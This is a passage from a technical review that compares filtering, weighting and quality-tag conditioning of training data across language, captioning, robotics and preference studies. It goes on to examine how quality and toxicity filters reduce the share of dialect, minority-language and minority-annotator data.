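- **Conditioning** put a "good" or "bad" token before all but a random 1% of sentences or lines. To generate text, the researchers started with the "good" token and blocked the "bad" one.

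They then scored 4,096 samples from each model with the same tools. As a rough measure of lost ability, they calculated how far each model's predictions differed from those of GPT-3 or, for code, the related model Codex.

Conditioning cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with plain training to 0.0011. It was the only method on the best trade-off curve for all three goals, so no other method beat it on both the score and the measure of ability. Filtering always came first or second on the scores, and it beat conditioning on code style. But it moved the model further from GPT-3 or Codex than any other method on personal information and code style. Both versions of weighting improved the scores only slightly and reduced the model's ability considerably.

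The measure of ability may have understated the ability of models trained on filtered data. A model trained only on tidy code will be bad at predicting the untidy code that Codex sometimes writes, even if it programs equally well. On HumanEval, the test of writing short programs, filtering was the only method that matched plain training when models had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditioning did no better there than filtering or weighting.

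The main confound is that the filter removed whole documents while the tags marked single sentences or lines. Suppose a document has 50 sentences, one with a toxicity score of 0.9 and the rest near zero. Its average is about 0.018, more than 20 times the filter's threshold of 0.00078, so the filter discards 49 clean sentences along with the toxic one. With conditioning, only the toxic sentence is tagged as bad, and the model learns normally from the others. Korbak and colleagues found that conditioning worked much better with tags on sentences than on documents, so the finer scores probably explain part of its lead over filtering. Rathi and Radford later showed that filtering can be fine-grained too, by removing single tokens.

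The experiments barely tested weighting. The toxicity scores ran from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so the most toxic sentence possible still had 37% of the weight of a perfectly clean one. For personal information, β was 10, so a sentence with one personal detail in every 20 characters had a score of −0.05 and a weight of 0.995, which is almost the same as no weighting. The researchers chose these values of β by trial, so stronger weighting may have done worse. The weighted toxicity runs also used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did, so they updated the model a sixteenth as often, which may explain some of the lost ability.

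Adding the tags earlier in training helped by lowering the score for personal information. The score was 0.0013 when the tags were present throughout training, 0.0018 when the researchers added them for the second half, and 0.0023 when they added them for the last tenth.

### Fine-tuning a chat assistant

Hu and colleagues compared the three methods in fine-tuning, with a model of 8 billion parameters and scores from a reward model. They also trained a model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 marked the answers to 160 prompts from two collections:

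| Training | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 |
| Weighting | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 |
| Conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 |

Human raters also ranked conditioning and reinforcement learning about equally at the top and weighting last. But they preferred the filtered model to the plain one, whereas GPT-4 preferred the plain one. The raters judged how rich, clear and friendly the answers were and ignored whether they were true, so the comparison is weak evidence about factual errors.

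GPT-4 scored filtering and weighting below plain fine-tuning, probably because the plain model had different training data. It was trained on about 100,000 demonstrations. The other methods started from this model and trained it further on a mixture of demonstrations and responses from preference data. Annotators may have rejected some of those responses. Nobody trained a plain model on this mixture.

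The weighted model is a fair substitute for that missing run, because its weights were mild. Filtering gained 0.43 points over it, and conditioning gained 1.44. Conditioning may also have benefited from more tuning. Hu and colleagues report only one filter threshold and one temperature, but they describe the requested score of 5.0 as a better choice than scores typical of the data, which suggests that they tried others.

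In one of their examples, the model answered a question about time management with a list of practical steps when they requested a score of 5.0. When they requested −5.0, it produced an instruction to write Python code for differential equations, presumably because it had learned from low-scoring responses that were often off topic.

### Captioning web images

The comparison closest to ordinary label noise comes from image captioning, where a caption that doesn't describe its image is a wrong label. In *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning*, Kang, Mun and colleagues (2022) trained models on about 3 million web images and their accompanying text. They scored each pair's reliability by how similar the image and text were according to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

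The filter kept pairs with a similarity above 0.3, weighting multiplied each loss by the similarity, and conditioning sorted the pairs into eight levels and requested level 7 in use. All the models had the same design and number of training steps. CIDEr, the main measure, compares a model's captions with ones that people wrote:

| Method | CIDEr, MSCOCO images | CIDEr, nocaps images | Captions that retrieve the right image first |
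|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 47.6 | 41.6 | 25.4% |
| Weighting | 50.9 | 43.9 | 28.8% |
| Filtering | 54.7 | 49.0 | 31.6% |
| Conditioning | 62.0 | 54.9 | 40.0% |

The last column is the least convincing. Even captions written by people retrieved the right image only 34.6% of the time. The search also used the same version of CLIP that had set the levels for conditioning, so a model can do well on this measure by writing captions that suit CLIP. The CIDEr scores don't have this problem.

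Kang and colleagues tuned the filtering threshold on MSCOCO itself, choosing the best of six, but they took the filter's scores from a smaller version of CLIP than they used for conditioning. Filtering with the larger version's scores would show how much of the 7.4-point gap on MSCOCO comes from better scores. Weighting was again mild, since a pair with a similarity of 0.35 counted only 2.3 times as much as one at 0.15.

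They also examined how conditioning deals with bad captions. They trained two models for much longer, so that both memorised their data, and counted how many training captions each one reproduced exactly:

| Model | Badly matched captions | Well-matched captions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 5,350 | 8,092 |
| Conditioning, level 3 requested | 10,527 | 225 |
| Conditioning, level 7 requested | 47 | 10,562 |

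The conditioned network memorised many bad captions, but it produced them almost only when the researchers requested a low level. This is good evidence for the usual explanation of why conditioning works, though it also means the bad captions are still in the model.

Fine-tuning on clean data can shrink conditioning's advantage over filtering. After Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and conditioned models on human captions from MSCOCO, the gap on MSCOCO fell from 7.4 points to 3.0. On nocaps, which includes many kinds of object missing from MSCOCO, the gap stayed at about 6 points. A developer who plans to fine-tune on clean data can therefore expect conditioning to help mainly with subjects those data don't cover.

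### Robot demonstrations

*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison so far. It uses three robot-control models, π0.5, SmolVLA and X-VLA, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The pretraining data were 5,000 demonstrations that people recorded by steering a simulated robot arm, sometimes with hesitations and detours. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 354 demonstrations of 24 other tasks and tested it in 1,200 trials.

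They scored quality by progress towards the goal, either over ten video frames or over a whole demonstration. They defined progress in two ways, one of which gave the arm separate credit for approaching the object before touching it. Filtering kept the best-scoring half of the data and repeated it. Weighting gave the best stretches at most twice the weight of stretches with no progress. Conditioning added a tag to the instruction, from "Quality: 1" to "Quality: 5". For each model, all methods had the same starting point, demonstrations, number of updates and test layouts.

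On 50 demonstrations, the scores correlated with human judgements at 0.61 or 0.53, depending on the definition of progress. The researchers also ran the random-subset control on SmolVLA and X-VLA. With the definition that counts the approach as progress, filtering beat a random half of the data by 1.1 to 5.8 percentage points. With the other definition, filtering short stretches was 3 points worse than random selection for X-VLA.

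The headline result is that conditioning on the quality of whole demonstrations, with credit for the approach, beat plain imitation in all three models:

| | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with plain imitation | 57.4% | 5.1% | 25.8% |
| Success with conditioning | 58.0% | 8.8% | 27.8% |
| Relative gain | 1% | 74% | 8% |
| Gain in percentage points | 0.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Mean relative gain over three training runs | 3.9% | 23.4% | 5.6% |
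| Standard deviation across the runs | 5.8 | 45.4 | 5.4 |

The 74% is mostly luck. It comes from a single training run of a model that rarely succeeded. The average over three runs was 23%, so the other two must have averaged a loss of about 2%. Across all three models, conditioning beat plain imitation in six of nine runs, tied in one and lost in two. With so few runs, none of the average gains is clearly different from zero.

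Conditioning also had an advantage because only the conditioned models were given the tag "Quality: 5" in fine-tuning and in use. When Yan and colleagues gave the same tag to models with plain pretraining, success changed by −0.3 points for π0.5, +0.8 for SmolVLA and +1.8 for X-VLA. Nearly all of X-VLA's 2.1-point gain could therefore come from adding a constant phrase to its instructions, even though such a phrase carries no information about quality.

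The ranking of the methods depended on the model. X-VLA did better with filtering than with conditioning in all four combinations of progress definition and scoring unit. SmolVLA generally did best with conditioning. For π0.5, conditioning and weighting were about equal on average and filtering was worse. These rankings come from one training run per setting, and the published results over three runs don't compare filtering with conditioning.

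Usually, conditioning worked better with one score for a whole demonstration, and filtering worked better with scores for short stretches. Yan and colleagues suggest that keeping the same tag throughout a demonstration helps the model recognise an overall style of execution, while a fine-grained filter can keep the useful parts of a clumsy demonstration. Korbak and colleagues, however, got better results from conditioning with finer tags, so a developer should test more than one unit of scoring.

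In a final test with a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 76 of 240 trials (31.7%) after plain pretraining in simulation and 78 of 240 (32.5%) after conditioned pretraining. Without any pretraining in simulation, it succeeded in only 9.6%, so having the demonstrations mattered much more than tagging them. The researchers didn't test filtering or weighting on the real robot.

### Studies with a missing run

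Other studies are often cited as evidence for tags over filtering, but they lack a run that would settle the question.

In an appendix, Cui and colleagues tested whether a developer could discard text with low grades. They continued training their 7.5-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, using only the top grade, the top two grades or the top three, for one to eight passes. At the same compute, the models trained on more grades scored higher on both mathematics tests, and the gap widened with more training. With the top grade alone, scores began to fall after about 10²¹ operations.

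That much compute is enough to train on about 22 billion tokens, which is nearly four passes through the entire mathematical collection and more passes through the top grade alone. The decline therefore looks like the usual harm from repeating a small dataset. It also fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that large models with enough training benefit from text that filters would reject.

But every set in this test had tags, including the filtered ones, so the results show that text with middling grades is worth keeping when it has a tag, but not whether tagged text beats a filtered set without tags. The comparison also covers only the top three grades, so it doesn't test the worst text, which a developer would most want to remove.

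Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harmfulness and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. They gave all the models safety training, fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken that training, and measured how often harmful requests still succeeded:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
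|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten versions of mildly harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus tags on harmful text | About 8% |

Filtering alone made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues argue that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This needn't conflict with Rathi and Radford's success in filtering out medical text, because they wanted to keep a model from learning a subject, whereas safety training has to teach the model to recognise harmful requests.

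The tag is a special marker that appears at random points in harmful passages during pretraining. When the model writes, a search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations that the tag is most likely to follow. The drop from 20% to about 8% is large, but the researchers added the tags only after they had rewritten the harmful text and added the refusals and moral education. Without a run that tags the original text and changes nothing else, the study can't show that tagging beats filtering.

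In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) trained a small image generator with seven quality scores as inputs. It scored 57 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions, compared with 52 for a model trained without those inputs, and it reached that model's final aesthetic score with a nineteenth of the training. They argue that conditioning makes filtering unnecessary, but their main experiments don't include a filtered model. They do show the danger of relying on one score, since a model conditioned only on the aesthetic score got the highest aesthetic score but only 33 on GenEval.

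### The results side by side

| Study and setting | Signal | Winner | Margin | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues: pretraining, text and code | Toxicity, personal information, code style | Conditioning overall, filtering on code style | Toxicity of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for plain training | Filter removed documents, tags marked sentences or lines |
| Hu and colleagues: fine-tuning a chat model | Reward model score | Conditioning | 7.06, against 6.05 for filtering | No plain run on the same data |
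| Kang and colleagues: image captions | Match between image and text | Conditioning | CIDEr of 62.0, against 54.7 for filtering | Filter used a smaller model's scores |
| Yan and colleagues: robot demonstrations | Progress towards the goal | Varies by model | Conditioning beat plain imitation by 0.6 to 3.8 points | Few runs, and tags in fine-tuning for one method only |
| Cui and colleagues: mathematical text | Judge's grade | Keeping three grades | Grew with compute | Filtered sets had tags too |
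| Maini and colleagues: safety of web text | Harmfulness score | No direct test | Filtering alone 5 points worse than plain training | Tags tested only with rewritten text |

None of the four full comparisons tested weighting strongly, because the best examples counted at most about three times as much as poor ones. Weighting ranked low in three of the studies, but this is evidence only against mild weights, not against the learned weights that Driss and colleagues used. Kang and colleagues also made ten passes through their data, so the weights may have lost their effect during training.

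The studies are also limited by their signals, most of which measure the style or usefulness of an output. None used labels from annotators with different error rates, as in the example with careful and careless raters, so applying their results to that case takes some guesswork.

### The runs a fair comparison needs

A developer who wants to compare tags with filtering needs to vary them separately. That takes four runs, plus a random subset as a control. Suppose they give these accuracies:

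| Data | No tags | Quality tags |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 60% | 66% |
| Best-scoring half | 64% | 67% |
| Random half | 58% | |

Filtering alone gains 4 points over plain training and tagging alone gains 6, so tagging is better if the developer can use only one. But doing both works best, so the low-scoring half does slight harm even with tags. Korbak and colleagues' design does not include a run that combines them, and Cui and colleagues' appendix does not include a filtered run without tags.

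Two more runs test whether the tags work by conveying quality. One is the run with shuffled tags from the section on conditioning. Yan and colleagues included the other, in which a model with plain pretraining gets the "high" tag in fine-tuning and in use.

Weighting should be about as strong as the filter it is compared with. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping the best half raises the average score by 0.8 standard deviations. Exponential weights with a temperature of 1.25 standard deviations raise it by the same amount and leave an effective sample size of 53% of the data, close to the filter's 50%. The developer should also try a few temperatures above and below 1.25.

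Every method should use scores from the same model. The best unit may differ between methods, so the developer should try the same units for each. Other settings should get equal tuning too, so a developer who tries five tags for conditioning should try five thresholds for filtering and five temperatures for weighting, then choose the best of each on a separate set of examples. All runs should have the same number of updates. Filtering, weighting and conditioning all need compute to score the data, and a comparison with plain training should count it.

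The final measure should also be independent of the scores used in training. Korbak and colleagues used the same toxicity classifier to score the training text and the models' output, so a model that had learned to write toxic text the classifier misses would have looked safe. Human judgements on a sample of outputs would catch this.

Finally, each method needs several training runs with different random seeds. If Yan and colleagues' average gains and standard deviations are accurate, an 80% chance of confirming the gain would require about 10 runs per method for X-VLA, 20 for π0.5 and 30 for SmolVLA. Few developers can afford that many runs with a large model. They can repeat the comparison on a small model, though the ranking may change with size, or treat differences of a few per cent as a tie and choose the method that is easiest to maintain.

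## What each method does to diversity and bias

Filtering, weighting and conditioning can each raise a model's average score while making the model worse for a particular group of people or kind of text, because reliability scores are often less accurate for some groups than for others.

### How uneven errors change the data

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 good examples, 100 of them from one group, such as speakers of a dialect. A filter wrongly rejects 30% of the group's good examples and 10% of everyone else's. It keeps 70 of the group's examples and 810 of the others, so the group's share falls from 10% to 8.0%. A second filter with the same error rates leaves 49 and 729, a share of 6.3%.

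| Method | Group's good examples in training | Group's share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 100 | 10% |
| One filter | 70 | 8.0% |
| Two filters | 49 | 6.3% |
| Weights averaging 0.7 for the group and 0.9 for others | 100 | 8.0% |
| Conditioning | 100 | 10%, but 8.0% of the examples tagged "high" |

Each filter multiplies the ratio of the group's examples to everyone else's by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. Five filters in a row would cut the group's share to 3.1%, and developers of language models often chain filters for language, format, toxicity and quality. The 3.1% figure assumes that the filters make mistakes independently. If the second filter rejects examples for the same features as the first, few such examples will be left to reject, and the share will stay closer to 8%.

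Weighting shifts the shares just as much. If the same scores give the group's good examples an average weight of 0.7 and the others 0.9, the group has 70 out of 880 units of weight, again 8.0%. But weighting has better coverage because all 100 examples stay in the training set. If only one person in the group wrote about some subject, the model still trains on that example.

A developer who knows which examples belong to the group can restore its share after filtering by giving the remaining 70 a weight of 9/7, but this doesn't recover what the other 30 contained. A filter that penalizes dialect will tend to keep the dialect speakers' most standard writing, so the remaining examples are a poor sample of how the group writes.

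### Whose writing text filters remove

Real filters can be more uneven than the one in this example. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 public collections of training text. One collection, C4, exists both with and without a filter that drops pages containing words from a block list. Their counts imply that the filter removed 37% of the documents that a classifier identified as African American Language, compared with 8% of all documents. The mix of dialect features in the remaining text also changed. Omitting "is", as in "he running", was the feature they detected most often before filtering, but it was far less prominent afterwards.

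The true removal rate for good dialect writing is uncertain because the classifier was often wrong. Annotators who speak the dialect found its features in fewer than half of the texts they checked, and in only 23% of those the classifier was most confident about. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The block list also removed many texts that the annotators thought a language model should not produce.

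The study also tested 16 more recent filters, and 13 of them gave lower scores to African American Language than to the English typical of white Americans. It chose the texts with the same classifier, so here too some of the low scores may have gone to lists of names that a filter should remove.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter for GPT-3, a classifier that separates Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from ordinary web pages. They applied it to articles from US high school newspapers, so they knew where each text came from. Articles from larger schools and from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores.

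These effects were modest. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. All the school characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Part of the difference between schools may therefore come from what their students chose to write about.

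These preferences are harder to defend because the filter did not clearly favour accurate or well-written text. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores for news outlets with good and bad records on accuracy. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the student was answering.

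Nait Saada and colleagues propose a more general test of whether a score measures quality. Clean text should be easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should predict even messy text better than a model trained on messy text does. This held when they made the messy documents artificially, but not when they used a quality classifier to separate clean documents from messy ones. They conclude that such classifiers mostly measure similarity of style or subject.

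The broadest audit is *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), which used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had written them, then applied ten filters to another page from each site. One filter favoured pages similar to those that Reddit users link to. When it removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 31% of those by home inspectors. When it kept only the top 10%, it kept 43% of those by game developers.

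Some of the expected biases did not appear. Nearly all the filters kept more pages by individuals than by organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. Some large differences had causes other than bias. A set of simple rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 19% from legal sites, but many of the fashion pages were lists of products that had probably accompanied pictures.

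The labels used to train toxicity filters are another source of bias. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that annotators unfamiliar with African American English often label harmless examples of it as toxic. Comments that mention minorities are also labelled toxic more often, partly because minorities are frequent targets of abuse. Fine-tuning GPT-2 only on comments labelled non-toxic made it worse at predicting harmless tweets of all kinds, especially those in African American English or with words such as "gay" and "Muslim".

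### Filtering in other languages

Filters for English can remove English text from countries where other languages are common. In Lucy and colleagues' audit, one language-identification program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from an East Asian site as a page from a Northern European site. Some of the removed pages included paragraphs in another language, and on others the program mistook local names for foreign text. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes the loss of minority dialects and of languages with little text online to unreliable language identification.

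Many of those languages have too little good text to train their own quality classifier. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that a classifier trained on many languages often does better than one trained on a single language.

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, tested whether English standards of quality can be transferred to other languages without also transferring English cultural preferences. They translated documents from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with an English classifier, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. They then kept the top 10% of documents in each language.

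With this filter, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 61.6% on CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures. A filter built from examples in each language gave 61.4%, and a network trained only on English text gave 59.3%. This suggests that the translated documents helped, although a gap of two points could be chance. The comparison doesn't show whether filtering reduces cultural knowledge, because it has no model given the same further training on unfiltered text. On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, such a model scored 38.0%, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on filtered text.

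The network gave lower scores to languages missing from its training data, though it still ranked encyclopedia-style text above ordinary web pages. A single threshold for all languages would therefore have removed too much text in those languages. Keeping the top 10% of each language avoids this, and a developer can do the same for dialects or regions if the developer can identify them.

Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, found that a filter trained only on English examples raised accuracy in French, German and Chinese by 2–4%. They didn't examine whose text the filter removed. In another experiment, models trained on educational text written in Chinese did better on a Chinese knowledge test than models trained on English educational text translated into Chinese. Even a good English-based filter therefore doesn't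 replace collecting local material.

### Sincere disagreement and careless mistakes

Scoring annotators by agreement can make a group of them look unreliable because of their opinions. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of responses. On 80 pairs, everyone prefers the same response. On the other 20 pairs, 70% of raters sincerely prefer one response and 30% the other, and the same people are in the minority each time. Every rater clicks the wrong button 5% of the time.

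The majority vote on the 20 contested pairs follows the larger group. A minority rater therefore matches the vote on 95% of the 80 agreed pairs but only 5% of the contested ones, or 77% overall. A careless rater who shares the majority's tastes but clicks at random on 40% of pairs also matches the vote 77% of the time.

| Rater | Matches the majority vote | Gives the same answer when asked again | Mismatches on contested pairs |
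|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 90% | 1 of 5 |
| Sincere minority | 77% | 90% | 19 of 23 |
| Careless | 77% | 65% | about 5 of 23 |

A filter that requires 80% agreement removes both the careless and the minority raters. Without the minority, support for the majority's answer on contested pairs rises from 68% to 95%, so a model trained on the remaining labels learns a consensus that doesn't exist. The filter also discards the minority's ordinary judgements on the other 80 pairs. Weighting by agreement has a milder version of the same effect, as does the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which assumes one true answer per item.

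The opposing view is that much apparent disagreement isn't opinion at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether an annotation expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They distinguish four cases:

- The annotator has no view and answers only because the task requires it.
- The annotator forms a view on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind.
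- The rating results from a problem with the task, such as confusing instructions.
- The annotator has a genuine preference.

PRISM contains 44 cases in which someone rated exactly the same exchange twice with scores at least 15 points apart. Of these, 25 were judged to reflect no real view, 14 a view formed on the spot, 4 a problem with the task and only 1 a genuine preference. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't show how common genuine preferences are in the whole dataset.

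Ratings also depend on how a request is worded. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, 17% of paired ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't think carelessness explains all of the inconsistencies, because annotators who had passed attention checks were also inconsistent. A developer would still have little reason to preserve most of these answers as minority opinions.

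However, removing inconsistent annotators can introduce its own bias. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of requests, removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful. The rating scale may partly explain why more consistent annotators gave higher ratings, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study didn't test whether removing these annotators leads to a better reward model.

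### Telling the two apart

The simplest test is to ask raters some questions twice. In the example above, minority raters would give the same answer to about 18 of 20 repeated pairs and careless raters to about 13, which is usually enough to distinguish them. For someone who labels 500 pairs, 20 repeats add 4% more labels. The repeats should come long enough after the originals that people have forgotten their answers. They should also show the two responses in the opposite order, because otherwise someone who always clicks on the left would appear perfectly consistent.

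Repeats work best on pairs where most people have a clear preference, even if they don't all have the same one. If two responses are so close that a careful rater would choose one of them 60% of the time, that rater will make the same choice on a repeat only 52% of the time.

Another test is whether a person's choices are consistent. Someone who sincerely prefers short answers should choose them across many prompts, while a careless rater's unusual choices will have no pattern. Sincere raters also differ from the majority mainly on questions that divide other people, as the last column of the table shows.

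Neither test detects a rater who has consistently misunderstood the task. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking raters for a short reason on a sample of items can reveal this. So can showing them the pooled answers later, as Chew and colleagues did. A rater who then withdraws an answer probably made a mistake, while one who defends it probably disagrees.

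Consistency tests may also be fairer to minorities than agreement scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographics and ideology explained almost none of the variation in consistency, though they couldn't rule out small effects.

### Training on minority preferences

Once a developer knows that a disagreement is sincere, they have to decide how the model should handle it. The "minority-aware" version of DPO for image generators in *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) favors the majority by reducing the influence of minority labels. During training, it compares several saved versions of the model and lowers a pair's weight if those versions contradict the pair's label and vary in how strongly they do so.

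Zhang and colleagues recognise that minority labels include both mistakes and unusual tastes. In one of their examples, 18 of 25 people preferred one image and 7 preferred the other. But their method treats mistakes and unusual tastes alike, because it measures only how poorly a label fits what the model has learned. They support the method partly with a test in which flipping 20% of labels at random erased about half of DPO's improvement on an automatic measure of image quality. Random flips don't imitate a shared taste, so the test gives little reason to suppress the preferences of the 7 people in the minority.

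Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, take the opposite approach with Group Distributional Preference Optimization, or GDPO, the belief-based version of DPO mentioned earlier. A token such as "very bad job" states the belief before each response. Training has two parts:

1. The model learns to produce each belief as often as people in the group hold it.
2. For each belief, DPO trains the model to prefer a response that expresses it over one that expresses another belief.

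The second part is a form of conditioning. Each label comes with its own belief token, so two people with opposite views no longer give contradictory labels for the same input.

Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on survey questions about world affairs, with responses written by GPT-3.5. The table shows how far the beliefs of a model with 2.8 billion parameters were from those of each country's respondents, where 0 is a perfect match:

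| Country | Plain fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO moved the model much further from the real distribution than plain fine-tuning did. As DPO training went on, the model became less likely to favour responses that matched the least common belief, whereas GDPO made it more likely to. Most of GDPO's gain in matching the distribution came from the first part of its training, which optimises that match directly. The models were small, each learned the views of only one country, and GDPO needs data that state people's beliefs. GDPO also gave the closest match on real film reviews, where the star rating served as the belief.

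Matching the distribution of preferences can satisfy fewer users than always giving the most popular answer. If 70% of users prefer one kind of answer and 30% another, a model that always gives the majority's answer satisfies 70% of users, and none of the minority. A model that gives each answer in proportion satisfies 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Minority users then get their preferred answer 30% of the time rather than never, while majority users get theirs 70% of the time rather than always.

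Only a model that can predict which answer each user prefers can satisfy everyone. An annotator-conditioned reward model makes this possible if the developer conditions it on annotators like the user instead of a typical annotator. When the user's preference can't be predicted, a response that presents both views may be better than one that picks a view at random. On questions of fact, a developer shouldn't train the model to match the distribution of people's answers, because it would then repeat a false belief held by 30% of people about 30% of the time.

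### How a quality tag can bring the bias back

Conditioning keeps all of the group's examples, but the developer's choice of tag can undo much of the benefit. In the first example, the scorer gives the "high" tag to 70 of the group's good examples and 810 of the others. A model that has learned these frequencies and writes freely with the "high" tag will produce the group's kind of text 8.0% of the time, the same rate as if the developer had filtered the data. With conditioning, however, the developer can change the tag or leave it out without retraining, provided that the model also saw untagged examples in training.

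Output can become narrower in the same way. Suppose 60% of good answers explain every step and 40% are brief, but both kinds are equally good. If a scorer gives the "high" tag to 90% of the detailed answers and only 30% of the brief ones, 82% of the model's answers will be detailed when it is conditioned on that tag.

The evidence from real models is mostly indirect. For example, Cui and colleagues' "high" tag changed the style of the programs their model wrote. The comparisons in the previous section mainly report averages, which don't show how tags affect particular groups.

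Xu and colleagues' detoxification study provides the closest measurement. One method they tested, GeDi, leaves the main model unchanged and uses a second, smaller language model to steer each word away from toxic text. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in the English associated with white Americans. The ratio rose as they strengthened the steering, reaching almost 400 at the strongest setting. Another steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

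A quality tag is unlikely to have such an extreme effect, because the model learns what the tag means from text, while GeDi changes the probabilities directly and can do so with any strength. But the bias would have the same cause, a scorer that wrongly rates dialect as toxic. Xu and colleagues expected models with control codes to have similar biases, though they didn't test any.

### Checks for bias and lost variety

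The first check is to compare the share of good examples that the filter removes from each group. Overall removal rates can mislead, because a group whose labels really are worse should lose more examples. With 100 trusted good examples per group, a developer can clearly distinguish a 30% removal rate from a 10% one, but reliably distinguishing 15% from 10% takes nearly 700 per group. For weighting, the developer can compare the average weight of good examples in each group, and for conditioning, the share of good examples that get the top tag. If there are several filters, the developer should also measure removal after the last one, since small differences compound.

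Groups are often hard to identify, as the errors made by Deas and colleagues' dialect classifier show. Identifying them from known facts, such as the source website, region, language or annotator, is safer than guessing from the text. If only a classifier is available, people who know the dialect should check a sample of its decisions.

To check coverage, a developer can count the examples for each combination of group and topic before and after filtering, and look for combinations that have nearly disappeared. With weighting, the developer can check the effective sample size of each combination instead. Reading a few hundred rejected examples can also reveal kinds of text that nobody thought to count.

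Developers should test output variety separately, because a model trained on varied data can still give uniform answers. They can sample perhaps 20 responses to each of a few hundred open-ended prompts, then compare the range of opinions, formats and lengths with that of a model trained without these methods. Length is especially worth checking because selecting data can change it unintentionally. With conditioning, developers should repeat the test for each tag the model might use. For questions of opinion, they can use survey results as a standard for how much the answers should vary.

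The most important check is to measure accuracy on trusted labels separately for each group. If a method raises accuracy by 2 points for 90% of users and lowers it by 10 points for the rest, the average still rises by 0.8 points. With about 400 labels per group, the margin of error is four points when accuracy is near 80%. Those labels should come from people who know the group's language and customs, because annotators who mistake its dialect for errors or abuse will make a biased model look accurate.
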